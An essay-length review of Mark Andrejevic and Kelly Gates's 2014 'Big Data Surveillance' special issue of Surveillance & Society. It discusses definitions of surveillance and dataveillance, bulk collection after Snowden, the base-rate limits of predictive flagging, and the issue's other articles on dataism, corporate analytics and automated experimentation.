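# Mark Andrejevic and Kelly Gates on Big Data Surveillance

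## The special issue, its editors and the surveillance debate of 2014

"Big Data Surveillance" is a twelve-page essay by the media scholars Mark Andrejevic and Kelly Gates. It introduces an issue of the journal *Surveillance & Society* that the two edited in 2014. The essay is about monitoring that starts without a suspect. A company or government agency gathers as much data as it can about everyone, keeps it, and later searches it for patterns it can act on. Andrejevic and Gates argued that this differs from older surveillance in more than scale.

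The essay is on pages 185 to 196 of volume 12, issue 2, according to Andrejevic's curriculum vitae (2014). The issue was out by 16 May 2014, when the political theorist Stuart Elden pointed his blog's readers to it. The Surveillance Studies Network, a charity registered in Britain, owns and runs the peer-reviewed, open-access journal. Five academics founded the journal about twelve years before the issue came out, according to the University of St Andrews' *Surveillance and Society* (2022), a notice for the journal's twentieth anniversary.

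### The editors

Andrejevic first studied surveillance through television. His doctoral dissertation (2001) was titled "The Kinder Gentler Gaze of Big Brother", and his first book, *Reality TV: The Work of Being Watched* (2004), was about programmes whose participants agree to live on camera. His next book, *iSpy* (2007), was about interactive media. He had written for *Surveillance & Society* three times before the special issue, in 2005, 2009 and 2010. During 2014 he left the University of Queensland for Pomona College in California.

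The book that bears most directly on the issue is Andrejevic's *Infoglut* (2013), which won an award from the Association of Internet Researchers the next year. It starts from information overload, in which people and institutions face more information than anyone can read. Those with enough computing power respond with data mining, using software to search for correlations, often without a hypothesis to test. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, reproduces a passage on what happens once an organisation has these tools. Andrejevic quotes the crime analyst Colleen McCue, who wrote that the techniques a phone company uses to predict which customers are about to leave can also serve in the fight against terrorism. The two tasks are much alike statistically, since both involve scoring people by how closely their records resemble those of earlier cases.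 Andrejevic concluded that "function creep", the reuse of data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, becomes "all but irresistible".

Most of these data come from services that people want. *No Life Stories*, a New Inquiry essay on Andrejevic's ideas, links surveillance to "solicitude", whereas it was once linked to suspicion. A phone that makes searching and messaging easier also records each search and message, and every new service of this sort gives a company more data for comparing one user with the rest.

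Gates, an associate professor of communication and science studies at the University of California, San Diego, had written *Our Biometric Future* (2011), a book on facial recognition. Facial recognition software measures the face in an image and compares the measurements with a stored set. A street camera that would otherwise record only strangers can put names to passers-by if it has access to a large file of licence photographs, including people nobody was looking for. Her keyword essay *Surveillance* gives the word's literal meaning as "watching over" and then lists what else it has come to cover, from tracking and examining to gathering data and invading privacy.

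Andrejevic came to the issue from work on commercial databases, and Gates from work on images of faces. Andrejevic also published an article of his own in 2014 on the "big data divide," his term for the inequality between those who mine data and those whom the data describe.

### What the issue inherited

Scholars of surveillance usually start from a definition by the sociologist David Lyon. Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, repeats his 2007 wording, which defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details", with the purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. An employer who logs each worker's hours every day and sets pay by the log meets every part of this definition, while someone who glances through the office window in passing does not. The definition is neutral about motive, and Lyon stresses that surveillance can be a form of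 care as well as control. The word "focused" is hard to apply to bulk collection, the gathering of data on a whole population without first selecting anyone in it, because the collector is attending to nobody in particular at the moment of collection. Lyon still kept the word in a 2014 version, "systematic, routine, and focused", which Murdock (2014), in *Digital Domesday*, quotes alongside a discussion of mass surveillance.

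An older influence is the panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. A ring of cells faces a central tower, and the inmates cannot tell whether a guard is looking out of it. Michel Foucault made the design a model of modern power in 1975. Prisoners who may be under observation at any moment learn to behave as if they always were, and so come to discipline themselves. A dummy camera in a shop works the same way. It records nothing, but it deters a thief who thinks it is real and has no effect on one who hasn't noticed it. The mechanism depends on people being aware that they may be watched, which is the part of the model that matters most for the argument Andrejevic and Gates went on to make.

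Lyon draws attention to a second example in Foucault's chapter. During the plagues of the seventeenth century, officials collected details of the victims to divide the population into categories and treat each differently. This sorting relied on written records, not on what the sick believed about a tower.

Dataveillance is the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate. Roger Clarke, an Australian specialist in information systems, recalls on *Roger Clarke's Dataveillance and Information Privacy Home-Page* that he created the term in 1986 by shortening "data surveillance", which the legal scholar Alan Westin had used in 1971. Clarke analysed the idea in *Information technology and dataveillance* (1988), where he warned that dataveillance was supplanting conventional surveillance techniques and needed stronger safeguards.

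Clarke distinguishes two kinds of dataveillance in *Why People Are Scared of the Public Sector*. Personal dataveillance follows an identified person, generally for a specific reason, as when a tax inspector opens one taxpayer's file. Mass dataveillance covers a group, generally to find individuals of interest within it, as when a welfare office checks its whole list of claimants against employers' payrolls to see who appears on both. So by 1988 Clarke had described monitoring that starts with a whole population and identifies suspects only at the end, and anyone who calls big data surveillance new has to show what it adds. Two of the issue's articles have "dataveillance" in their titles: *When big data meets dataveillance* (2014), on how companies use analytics, and José van Dijck's *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*.

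"Big data" was a looser term. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, gives the usual account, in which data grow in volume, velocity and variety, and new statistical methods are developed to handle them. It cites estimates of 1.8 zettabytes of data worldwide in 2011 and 4 zettabytes in 2013, a zettabyte being a trillion gigabytes. Data sets of this size force a change in method, because nobody can read them and only automated analysis can find anything in them. The New Inquiry's *The Anxieties of Big Data* describes how the British intelligence agency GCHQ set out to monitor millions of YouTube views and Facebook likes in real time, under the code name Squeaky Dolphin. An intelligence service has almost no interest in a single like, but it might be interested in a sudden shift in millions of them.

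Some scholars doubted that "big data" described a technology at all. Torin Monahan and Anders Albrechtslund organised sessions on surveillance and big data for an October 2013 meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, and the call for papers describes big data as a "fluid metaphor" for what analytics might do for institutions. This caution is useful because much of what people said about big data in these years concerned what it would soon make possible, and such promises can shape budgets and policies before any system fulfils them.

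### Hunt's talk and Snowden's documents

The Central Intelligence Agency made one such promise. On 20 March 2013 its chief technology officer, Ira "Gus" Hunt, spoke at Structure:Data, a technology conference in New York. insideHPC's *The CIA's Grand Challenges with Big Data* (2013), which takes its title from the talk, includes the video. News outlets picked out one sentence, which Common Dreams (2013) put at the top of its report the next day: "we fundamentally try to collect everything and hang on to it forever".

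HuffPost's *CIA's Gus Hunt On Big Data* reports Hunt's reason in full. The value of a piece of information becomes clear only when an analyst can connect it with another piece, which may arrive later, so nobody can tell whether an item is worth keeping when it comes in. Since an analyst cannot connect dots that the agency does not have, the agency tries to keep them all. This reasoning sets no stopping point, because any item might turn out to matter at some later date. The only limit is cost, as Hunt conceded when he said that storage becomes impractical at some scale and that he meant "forever" in quotation marks.

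Hunt was describing an ambition to an audience of technologists, so his talk is better evidence of how a senior official thought than of what the CIA held. He said it was "very nearly within our grasp" to compute on all the information that humans generate, and that the agency would then want the traces people leave without knowing it. He told his listeners that their phones, with their cameras, accelerometers and location chips, already made each of them a "walking sensor platform". Two days before the talk, the trade magazine *Federal Computer Week* had reported that the CIA had agreed to pay Amazon $600 million over ten years for cloud computing, though the agency did not comment.

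Hunt's own example does little to support his claim that the agency should collect everything. He referred to Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, who boarded an airliner with a bomb in his underwear despite repeated warnings about his intentions. HuffPost points out that a White House review found that the CIA already had all the data it needed to identify him. Nobody had connected that data, so the case can be read as an argument for better analysis, which was also a theme of the talk.

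The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts raised a more basic objection on its Privacy SOS website. *CIA Chief Technology Officer*, published there, cites a 2008 National Academy of Sciences study, which found it "not feasible" to use data mining successfully to prevent terrorism. Attacks are rare, and the people who commit them differ in background, motive and method, so software has no stable pattern to learn. Even a program that wrongly flagged only one person in ten thousand would flag 30,000 innocent people in a country of 300 million. These problems also weaken McCue's comparison in *Infoglut*, at least as a claim about results. A phone company can learn from many thousands of customers who have left, and it loses little when it mistakenly offers a loyal customer a discount. Andrejevic's point still holds, because an agency can be tempted to reuse data whether or not the reuse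 works.

It was not even clear whether the CIA mined data. Congress required agencies to report on their data mining, and the Department of Homeland Security and others did so, but the CIA submitted no report. HuffPost's *CIA Skips Congressionally Mandated Data Mining Report* (2013) found that the agency did no data mining under its own reading of the law.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), began to disclose the agency's classified documents through newspapers. The first story concerned a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The records showed which number had called which, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Almost all of them concerned people nobody suspected of anything. The programme put Hunt's reasoning into practice, since an agency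 can trace a new suspect's past contacts only if someone stored the records before the suspicion arose.

Later stories described the NSA's access to data held by internet companies. These disclosures overlapped with the themes of *Infoglut* because the companies had gathered the data for their own commercial reasons. In *Surveillance, Snowden, and Big Data*, published two months after the special issue, Lyon (2014) writes of the companies' "ambiguous complicity" and uses the disclosures as a starting point for examining the whole problem of surveillance and big data.

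This line of research predates Snowden's disclosures. Andrejevic's curriculum vitae lists a talk from December 2012 on sentiment analysis, the automated reading of moods and opinions in online posts, "in the Era of Big Data". The Snowden documents changed the size of the audience and the kind of evidence available to scholars. By the spring of 2014 the subject was prominent throughout the field. The abstract booklet for the Surveillance Studies Network's (2014) April conference in Barcelona lists a session on big data near the front of the programme. In May a White House report on big data concluded that more and more data about individuals would persist under the control of others. That August, campaigners in Australia used the slogan "Citizens, Not Suspects" to oppose a plan to make telephone and internet companies retain their customers' records.

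## How the introduction redefines surveillance

Andrejevic and Gates describe big data surveillance as "not selective". Whoever carries it out starts by "scooping up as much information as possible", works out later what is useful, and then intervenes in the world on the basis of the patterns that turn up. The passage is on page 190 of their introduction, and *From the Panopticon to the Snooper’s Charter*, an essay on Britain's 2016 surveillance law, reproduces it. Set beside Lyon's definition of surveillance as focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details, it leads to an argument in five steps:

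1. Surveillance in the usual sense has a target, and someone watches that target systematically.
2. Both conditions weaken when the aim is to capture everything and keep it.
3. The collector decides what the data are good for after collecting them.
4. What is new is the use of data to predict events and intervene in them, not the amount in storage.
5. Only those who control the data and the computing power can use the patterns, so power becomes more unequal.

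### One burglary, three investigations

Suppose the police think a man is burgling houses, and two detectives follow him for a week, writing down where he goes and whom he meets. This fits every part of Lyon's definition. The detectives focus on one person, work methodically, follow suspects as a routine part of their job, record personal details, and want to stop him.

Suppose the police have no suspect. Someone broke into a house between two and three in the morning, and the police ask a phone company, which keeps location records for all its customers, which phones were within a hundred metres at the time. The company finds forty. Thirty-one belong to people who live on the street, and the police look into the other nine. The company was not focusing on anyone when it recorded those locations. It kept the records for its own reasons, such as billing, and could not have kept them to catch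 this burglar, because the burglary had not happened yet. Lyon's 2014 wording, which Murdock quotes, requires attention "for a given purpose", and the police had no purpose until after the burglary. They begin to focus when they search the records, first on a place and an hour, and then on nine people, at least eight of whom had no part in the burglary if the burglar worked alone.

Police can use forecasting software without a suspect or a particular crime to solve. The software takes the dates and addresses of past break-ins, divides the city into squares and ranks them by risk for that night, and the police send cars to the highest-ranked squares. The focus is on places. If the software uses only dates and addresses, it processes hardly any personal details, so on Lyon's definition the police are barely watching anyone until an officer stops somebody in the street. It does process personal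 details if the police add phone locations or arrest records.

| Part of Lyon's definition | Following a suspect | Searching stored phone locations | Forecasting burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | Yes, on one man | Only once the search begins | On places, not people |
| Systematic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attention to personal details | Yes | Yes, though nobody reads most of them | Barely, if the software uses only dates and addresses |
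| Purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people | Yes | The police acquire theirs after the collection | Yes |

"Focused" holds up least well. "Systematic" holds up in all three columns if it means regular and methodical, since a phone network logs its handsets very regularly. The word is doubtful only if it means following a plan of what to record and why, because an agency that wants to keep everything has no such plan. The claim that surveillance no longer has a target is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it is no longer systematic.

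### Collecting first and targeting later

The phone search worked because the records already existed. *From the Panopticon to the Snooper's Charter* credits Andrejevic and Gates with the general point that a correlation which seems useless today may matter later, and that explaining some future event may require ten-year-old data. Hunt gave the same reason for keeping everything. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) notes that analysis can reveal relationships within a data set whether or not anyone generated the data for that purpose. In its medical example, researchers working with medical experts found early signs of potentially fatal conditions before patients had any symptoms.

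This makes it hard to apply a rule that organisations should collect only what they need. But the medical researchers did have a question in mind and experts to guide them. In his solo article *The Big Data Divide*, Andrejevic (2014) makes the same qualification, pointing out that data cannot determine which questions to ask. The relevance of a pattern depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

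One objection is that bulk collection often ends with individuals. The burglary inquiry began with every phone on the network and finished with nine people. *Individuals on alert*, an article on digital epidemiology, describes a similar narrowing in health surveillance. Google Flu Trends predicted where and when influenza would spread across a population, but not any one person's risk. Digital health surveillance has since moved to subgroups and then to individuals.

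"Not selective" is therefore accurate about how the data is collected but wrong about what may follow. Andrejevic's own book, *Infoglut*, emphasizes indifference. According to The New Inquiry's essay on the book, the familiar fear that Big Brother singles people out hides the possibly more troubling fact that he doesn't care about them. Nobody cared about the nine phone owners when the company stored their locations, so nobody had to justify storing them, yet the police could still turn to them afterwards. Targeted surveillance follows a different order. The detectives chose a man and then gathered facts about him, whereas the phone company had already gathered facts about everyone when the police chose from among them.

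Surveillance that starts with a whole list of people and ends with a few suspects is older than data mining. The welfare office in Clarke's account of mass dataveillance worked this way, but its officials knew they were looking for names on both the claims list and a payroll. They wrote the rule and the computer applied it. In data mining, the software looks for the rule as well as applying it, and this is more likely to be what is new.

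### Prediction and the tools that make it possible

Lyon doubted in 1994 that computers had fundamentally changed surveillance. In a passage Andrejevic discusses, he suggested that they made existing processes more efficient, more widespread and less visible. Andrejevic agrees that computerised surveillance continues older practices such as redlining, in which banks and insurers refused business to whole neighbourhoods. But he thinks it becomes something new with what he calls emergent sorting, where software finds patterns that nobody could have anticipated and that may have no explanation.

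Andrejevic's best example is an analysis of job applicants, which found that people who apply online using a browser they installed themselves, such as Firefox or Chrome, perform better and change jobs less often than people who use the browser that came with the computer. An employer can rank applicants this way without knowing why it works. A manager drawing up hiring criteria by hand would be unlikely to think of browser choice, as would an applicant trying to make a good impression.

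In another of his examples, Republican consultants in the United States discovered in the early 1970s that owners of Mercury cars were far more likely to vote Republican than owners of any other make. So people could find odd correlations long before anyone spoke of big data. One of the consultants later said they had lacked the money and the technology to use the finding. This fits the claim that what is new is how data is used, but it also suggests that part of the change was a fall in cost.

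Amoore and Piotukh, in *Life Beyond Big Data*, go further and argue that the size of the data matters less than the "little analytics", the algorithms that pick things out of it. They spent 2013 observing data-industry events and interviewing engineers and analysts. In one of their cases, a drug company they call Alpharm wanted to know why patients were switching to a rival epilepsy drug. Its analysts took posts from Twitter and online epilepsy support networks. Software split the sentences into words and symbols and cut the words down to their roots, so that "thinks" and "thinking" both became "think". It then mapped connections between terms, such as a brand name and a side effect, or fear and an important event in someone's life. The company wanted to learn about moods and habits that it did not expect patients to report in a survey.

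Alpharm's staff could have learned little from the unsorted posts. The tools picked out a few connections and discarded most of the surrounding material, including whatever else the patients were discussing. Amoore and Piotukh find that analytics in general are selective in this way, directing human attention to particular people and things. Even a collector who gathers data unselectively therefore ends up with a selective view, which is consistent with the claim that prediction matters more than storage. The amount of data stored still matters, because the police could not have found a burglar's phone in records that the company had deleted, and, as Andrejevic observes, a data miner looking for surprising correlations wants as large and varied a database as possible.

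### Whether the predictions deserve belief

An account of surveillance that gives prediction such a large role can end up repeating the claims of people who sell or run the systems. Aradau and Blanke (2015) say in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage* that this has happened. Security professionals used the supposed novelty of big data to justify new powers, and critical scholars adopted the same talk of a "game changer" to attack them. Critics who do this concede the officials' most useful premise, that the methods work. Aradau and Blanke prefer to check the claims against computer science. They think the agencies' methods, though secret, are unlikely to differ widely from the state of the art elsewhere.

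Andrejevic and Gates apply this to one of the defences that officials offered after Snowden's disclosures, that the NSA's telephone records were harmless because they were metadata, not the content of calls. But computers handle metadata more easily than conversation because it has a fixed structure, and the line between metadata and content is not always clear. A British parliamentary committee explained that the record of someone visiting Google counts as communications data, while the full web address counts as content because it includes the search terms.

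Another defence was that only machines look at the records. Theresa Shea, the NSA's director of signals intelligence, told a court that no person ever sees the vast majority of them. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) explains the appeal of this defence by noting that it would seem silly to worry about the phone company's computer adding up call minutes and printing a bill. The paper also cites a writer named Taipale, who denied that matching patterns across everyone's data puts everybody under investigation, and it treats this line of argument as a defence of blanket surveillance. The billing computer is a poor comparison, because a bill goes to the customer, who can dispute it, while the results of a search for suspects go to an officer who can visit the suspect.

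The third defence was that agencies need to collect everything in order to anticipate the next attack. Privacy SOS rejected the underlying assumption that data mining can identify terrorist threats. Some invented figures show what happens when the people sought are very rare. Suppose that 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are plotting attacks. Software checks everyone's records, detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everybody else. It flags 2,970 plotters. It also flags 299,997 innocent people. The share of flags that are right is

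2,970 ÷ (2,970 + 299,997) ≈ 0.0098,

or about one in a hundred. Better detection would hardly help, since catching every plotter would add only thirty correct flags. To make half the flags correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

The flags narrow the search a thousandfold, since a randomly chosen person has a one in 100,000 chance of being a plotter and a flagged person has a one in a hundred chance. An agency could argue that stopping one attack justifies ninety-nine fruitless inquiries. But if each inquiry takes an analyst a week, clearing the list would keep about 6,000 analysts busy for a year, and the plotters could act before they finished. A second automated check would shorten the list only if it used different evidence. If both checks flag the same innocent habit, such as frequent calls abroad, the same people will fail both.

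An advertiser can tolerate this error rate. Suppose software picks out people who may be expecting a baby, and a shop shows them an advertisement for prams. Each showing costs a tenth of a cent, and each sale brings $20 in profit. If one viewer in a hundred buys a pram, the shop spends ten cents to earn $20, and the other ninety-nine see an advertisement they don't need. Patrol planning can also tolerate many errors, because the police cars would be on patrol anyway. If a street has a one in a hundred chance of a break-in tonight and other streets have a one in a thousand chance, it makes sense to send a car there. On most nights there will be no break-in, and the police will have lost little. Residents may lose more if the extra patrols lead officers to stop more of them.

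Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how much harm a mistake does and who suffers it. Andrejevic is more careful here than the scholars whom Aradau and Blanke have in mind. In *The Big Data Divide* he calls it misleading to suggest that predictions could become so accurate that police might arrest people before they commit crimes. He quotes an analyst who cannot say what one shopper will do, but can say with 90% accuracy what a shopper who looks exactly like a million others will do. Organisations still act on such averages when they make decisions about individuals, and it makes no practical difference to someone refused credit or a job that the refusal rested on a probability.

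### The big data divide

The introduction ties this imbalance to ownership, since the patterns are "available only to those with access to the data and the processing power". In a passage that *From the Panopticon to the Snooper's Charter* attributes to Andrejevic alone, he calls big data surveillance "structurally asymmetrical" and says that the knowledge it produces serves those who control the databases.

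Giving people their own data would not close the gap. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, had proposed letting users download the data companies hold on them and mine it themselves. Andrejevic replies that one person's records are worth little in isolation. A news site recommends articles by comparing a reader with everyone else who has similar interests, which a reader with only their own history cannot do. Even someone who obtained everyone's data would be unable to store or process it. The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford had already distinguished the "Big Data rich" from the "Big Data poor", mainly with research in mind. Andrejevic extends the distinction to "sorters", who use the findings, and "sortees", whose lives the resulting decisions affect.

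Andrejevic's evidence on how the sortees feel comes from a telephone survey of 1,106 Australian adults, which the Social Research Centre in Melbourne conducted for him between 17 November and 14 December 2011. The centre called randomly chosen numbers, 642 landlines and 464 mobiles, and he weighted the answers to match the population. Of those surveyed, 59% thought that online companies gather too much personal information, and 56% opposed advertising tailored by tracking. Nearly all supported new laws. 96% wanted companies to have to delete a person's data on request, and 95% wanted them to have to notify people when collecting their data. Support for a do-not-track option was 92% or 95% (the article gives both figures). 73% said they needed to know more about what companies do with the information.

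Andrejevic followed the survey with three focus groups and 27 interviews of 30 to 45 minutes in Melbourne, Sydney and Brisbane. The word "powerless" came up, and several members of one seven-person group had written it in their notes. A 29-year-old woman explained why she did not read privacy policies: "I just click agree, because what else can I do?" Few participants could name a harm they expected. When he pressed them, they mentioned identity theft or targeted advertising, without much confidence.

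Andrejevic thinks people complain but keep using these services because they dislike the terms and see no alternative. Commentators often conclude instead that people don't care much about privacy, or that they have accepted a fair trade for convenience. Andrejevic attributes the vagueness to data mining itself, which aims to find uses that nobody foresaw. People can consent to something only if they have some idea of what it is, but when a user clicks "agree", the company itself may not know what it will do with the data. A clearer privacy policy would not help, because the company has nothing definite to put in it. For example, job applicants could not have agreed to let employers judge them by their browser before anyone had noticed that browsers predict performance.

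The survey supports the first part of this better than the second. It shows that many Australians disliked the collection of their data and felt ill-informed about it, and surveys in the United States found much the same. But it is easy to support a law in a telephone survey when the question mentions no drawbacks. The interviews and focus groups were small, and Andrejevic acknowledges that they skewed young and female. The 27 interviewees were aged 19 to 37, and 19 were women. People's vagueness about harm also doesn't show that they have sensed how unpredictable data mining is. They might be vague because they have never experienced any harm, and Andrejevic calls his reading speculative.

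Andrejevic's argument about consent rests on how data mining works, not on the interviews, and it would hold even if every user were content. It is strongest where a company may use data for any purpose it later discovers. A law that limited companies to the uses they had named would give people something definite to agree to, but it would also rule out many of the discoveries that companies collect the data to make. Andrejevic does not draft such a law in the article, but he ends by saying that people will have to find ways to limit how far this kind of sorting reaches and how opaque it is.

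## What the issue's other articles added and disputed

The seven articles that follow the introduction differ from Andrejevic and Gates, and from one another, on why people tolerate the collection of their data, how new that collection is and how well it works. None of them is written as a rebuttal of the introduction.

### Faith in data

Andrejevic's interviewees clicked "agree" because they saw no alternative. José van Dijck, a media scholar then at the University of Amsterdam, attributes the same behaviour to a belief she calls "dataism". In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, the first of the seven articles, she says people who hold this belief think that data give an objective view of human behaviour and trust the institutions that collect and interpret the data.

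Van Dijck first disputes the claim to objectivity. Datafication, the turning of unrecorded activities into data, had given researchers friendships, moods and casual conversation to study. Some called Twitter a "sensor" for earthquakes or a detector of political sentiment, and analysts compared reading tweets to taking a crowd's temperature. Unlike a thermometer, however, Twitter can affect what it is used to measure. Its algorithms favour influential users, and a party's supporters can post in bulk during a televised debate to shift the measured sentiment. Twitter's users were also not a cross-section of the public. A Pew report from February 2012 found that 15% of online adults used the service, and 8% used it daily.

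In one of van Dijck's examples, people who searched for "home mortgage" were searching for insurance and taxes six weeks later, furnishings after three months, and pools and patio accessories after six months. She denies that this sequence simply emerged from the records, because somebody had implicitly asked what new homeowners need to buy, which is an advertiser's question. A debt charity with the same records might have looked for searches about missed payments.

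In *The Big Data Divide*, Andrejevic makes the same point about questions, but van Dijck's argument also applies to data collection. Facebook can count likes because its designers built a button for them. Even a company that keeps all its data has only what its designers made recordable, so some of the selection happens before any data exist.

Van Dijck's second criticism is of trust in institutions. She argues that companies, governments and universities all want access to the same data and exchange staff and techniques, though people tend to think of them as separate and of governments as keeping the companies in check. By her account, Skype and its owner Microsoft worked with the CIA on Project Chess, which aimed to make Skype calls usable by law enforcement. When academics treat a platform's data as the best measure of public opinion, they give the company power over how to collect and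 interpret the evidence.

Van Dijck has less evidence that the public shares this faith. She cites a European study in which fewer than a third of the subjects would pay extra for a provider's promise not to use their data for marketing, but someone who expected the provider to break the promise wouldn't pay either. In a Pew survey she cites from July 2013, 70% of Americans believed that the government used the data it collected for purposes other than investigating terrorism. Van Dijck could attribute that distrust to Snowden's recent disclosures, but Andrejevic's Australian survey found a majority already unhappy with online companies in 2011. Resignation seems to describe the public better than dataism, which fits the researchers and technology writers van Dijck quotes, since they say in print that the size of large data sets makes up for their messiness.

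The article became the most cited in the issue. One likely reason is that "dataism" names an attitude, so a critic can find it in a hospital or a police force without knowing how the software works. The article also covers business, government and research together, so scholars in many fields have reason to cite it. Van Dijck (2017) restated the argument for a journal in São Paulo. Many authors use only one piece of the argument, however, so citations are a poor guide to agreement. Aho (2025), in *Dataveillance, Design, and the Demise of Interpretive Flexibility*, for instance, cites the article for its observation that designers can watch people use their products in real time.

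Van Dijck comes closest to the editors when she distinguishes surveillance, which has specific purposes, from dataveillance, which tracks people continuously for unstated purposes. Her definition of dataveillance is narrower than Clarke's, which also covers monitoring one person for a known reason. Her distinction is not independent support for the introduction, because she cites earlier work by Andrejevic in the same passage and thanks both editors for conversations on the topic.

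### What a company does with the records

In *When big data meets dataveillance*, Sara Degli Esposti examines the firms that use data rather than beliefs about data. She starts by noting that business writing praised analytics as a source of competitive advantage but hardly mentioned the monitoring that analytics depends on. She divides that monitoring into four activities: recorded observation, identification and tracking, analytical intervention, and behavioural manipulation.

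A supermarket loyalty card can involve all four. The till records a basket containing nappies (recorded observation). The card number links that basket to last month's, and to a name and address (identification and tracking). Analysts compare the household with thousands of others and estimate that it will stop buying nappies in the spring (analytical intervention). The supermarket then posts a voucher for toddlers' clothes (behavioural manipulation). The till records whether anyone redeems it, which gives the analysts new data.

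"Manipulation" is a strong word for sending the parents a voucher they may be glad to have. It fits better where customers can't tell that the firm is steering them, as when a firm's website shows higher prices to people the firm expects to pay them.

The second activity complicates the editors' picture of surveillance without a target. A supermarket can learn from anonymous baskets which goods sell together, but it has to recognise particular customers when they return in order to influence them, for example by posting them vouchers. It therefore needs to identify individuals from an early stage. Burglary forecasts don't have this requirement because they rank places.

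Degli Esposti and van Dijck also use "dataveillance" differently. Degli Esposti's definition includes the aim of regulating or governing behaviour, while van Dijck says the purposes are unstated. Both descriptions can fit a supermarket that issues a loyalty card to increase sales but doesn't yet know that nappy purchases will help it predict anything.

### From prediction to experiment

Reigeluth (2014) proposes replacing the word "data" with "digital traces", meaning fragments of past interactions or activities. "Data" comes from the Latin for "things given", which makes the records sound like ready-made facts. A trace is something a person left behind and someone else's equipment preserved. Reigeluth draws on Foucault and on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, to argue that these traces result from outside interventions whose logic can be found in the algorithms.

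Reigeluth (2015), in *Warum ›Daten‹ nicht genügen*, a German version of the article, compares self-tracking with predictive policing and treats self-control and control by others as interdependent parts of one system. A runner who buys a sports watch wants to see her records and change her habits, but she judges herself by targets that somebody wrote into the software, and her records help the company set targets for other people. Residents of a street that the police have marked as high-risk didn't ask for the forecast and may never see it. The comparison is less persuasive about escape, because the runner can leave the watch at home but the residents would have to move.

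Predictive policing also brings back the traditional surveillance that bulk collection seemed to leave behind. Marchesin (2026), in *La predictive policing vista dalla prospettiva dei surveillance studies*, divides it into two phases. The police first collect and store data, which Marchesin classes as dataveillance. Officers then watch the people or groups the analysis picks out, which is traditional surveillance. Marchesin warns that this second phase can have a "targeted" chilling effect, in which those people grow cautious about what they do. The effect is close to that of the panopticon, since it occurs only if they know or suspect that officers are watching. The editors' account of monitoring that works without people's awareness therefore describes the first phase better than the second.

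Martijn van Otterlo, a specialist in machine learning, thought that prediction would lead to automated experiments. The title of his article, *Automated Experimentation in Walden 3.0*, refers to *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. In the novel, a community's planners test different ways of arranging daily life and keep those that produce the behaviour they want. Many readers find the book unsettling because the residents are content.

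An experiment can show what changes people's behavior, which data mining can't. An employer who discovers that Firefox users stay longer in their jobs can use that to predict who will stay, but installing Firefox on everyone's computer probably wouldn't make anybody stay. By contrast, a shop might send visitors at random to two versions of a web page, 10,000 to each. If 300 people buy from the first version and 360 from the second, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Because the software assigned the visitors at random, the shop can be fairly confident that the difference came from the page and not from the kind of people who saw it.

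In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, software can run this process by itself. It tries an action, measures the result, and favours the actions that score well. The person who chooses how results are scored strongly influences what happens next, but may not know which actions the software will settle on. The editors describe organisations finding patterns and then intervening, whereas in an automated experiment each intervention also produces the data for the next one.

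Aho's study of the Nintendo game series *Super Smash Bros* shows what changes when designers can observe people and alter a product after selling it. Players of the 2001 version found glitches that skilled players could exploit, including a way to slide across the screen by dodging into the ground. Nintendo removed these techniques from the 2008 version, partly to help beginners. Many experts went back to the older game, and Nintendo couldn't change the copies it had already sold.

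The next two versions, from 2014 and 2018, sent data on play to Nintendo unless users switched this off. Nintendo issued fourteen updates to the 2014 version between November 2014 and July 2017, and twenty-eight to the 2018 version in its first three years. One update made 139 adjustments to the characters. The updates let the company observe and correct millions of players continuously, though they were not controlled experiments. Aho objects that people lose the freedom to use a product in ways its designers didn't intend. But players mostly accepted or welcomed the updates, and Aho acknowledges that the game became more balanced for most of them.

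Lindsay Thomas's *Pandemics of the Future* is about the time horizons of disease surveillance. Google executives had claimed that searches could reveal trends a week or two before official statistics, and in an epidemic such a warning could save lives. But officials would have to act before doctors had confirmed the outbreak. If they close schools and few people fall ill, they may be unable to tell whether the closures worked or the warning was false. Police face the same difficulty when they send cars to a predicted burglary and find nothing, so nights without a burglary are weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

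### How complete the capture is

The remaining two articles test the idea of near-total capture against particular systems. In *From self-tracking to smart urban infrastructures*, Klauser and Albrechtslund (2014) compare people who measure themselves with cities that use software to manage traffic, energy and transport. They present it as a research agenda based on their own exploratory work, so it is more useful for the comparison than for findings about users or cities.

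Their self-tracking example is Withings, a company that sold bathroom scales and blood pressure monitors with an internet connection. Its "health mate" service combined the readings with data from separate apps for running, sleep and personal goals. On the urban side they examine IBM's Smarter Cities programme, which covered everything from policing to energy use. Klauser and Albrechtslund find common features in four areas:

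- Agency: users of the scales know that they are monitoring themselves, while people in a smart city often don't know what the systems record. In both cases people leave software to work out what the data mean.
- Time: the software evaluates people and events as they happen, where a training diary or an annual traffic count would be read later.
- Space: a reading taken in a bathroom can go to a doctor or onto Twitter, and a city's systems range from chips in tickets to border controls.
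- Norms: the software classifies and ranks. Withings promised to make sure that customers exercised "as much as you should", which assumes that somebody has decided how much that is.

They call big data a gradual evolution in the ability to connect sources and analyse them automatically, not something fundamentally new, and they quote Lyon's 2007 definition of surveillance without proposing to change it. This is reasonable for the bathroom scales, because people have long weighed themselves and kept training diaries, and the change is that the readings are now sent outside the home.

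They also say that no clear line now separates "surveyors" from "surveyed", which conflicts with Andrejevic's division between sorters and sortees. Someone who steps on the scales is both, but she sees only her own weight, while the company can compare the weights of all its customers. Andrejevic's point about downloaded data therefore applies here too.

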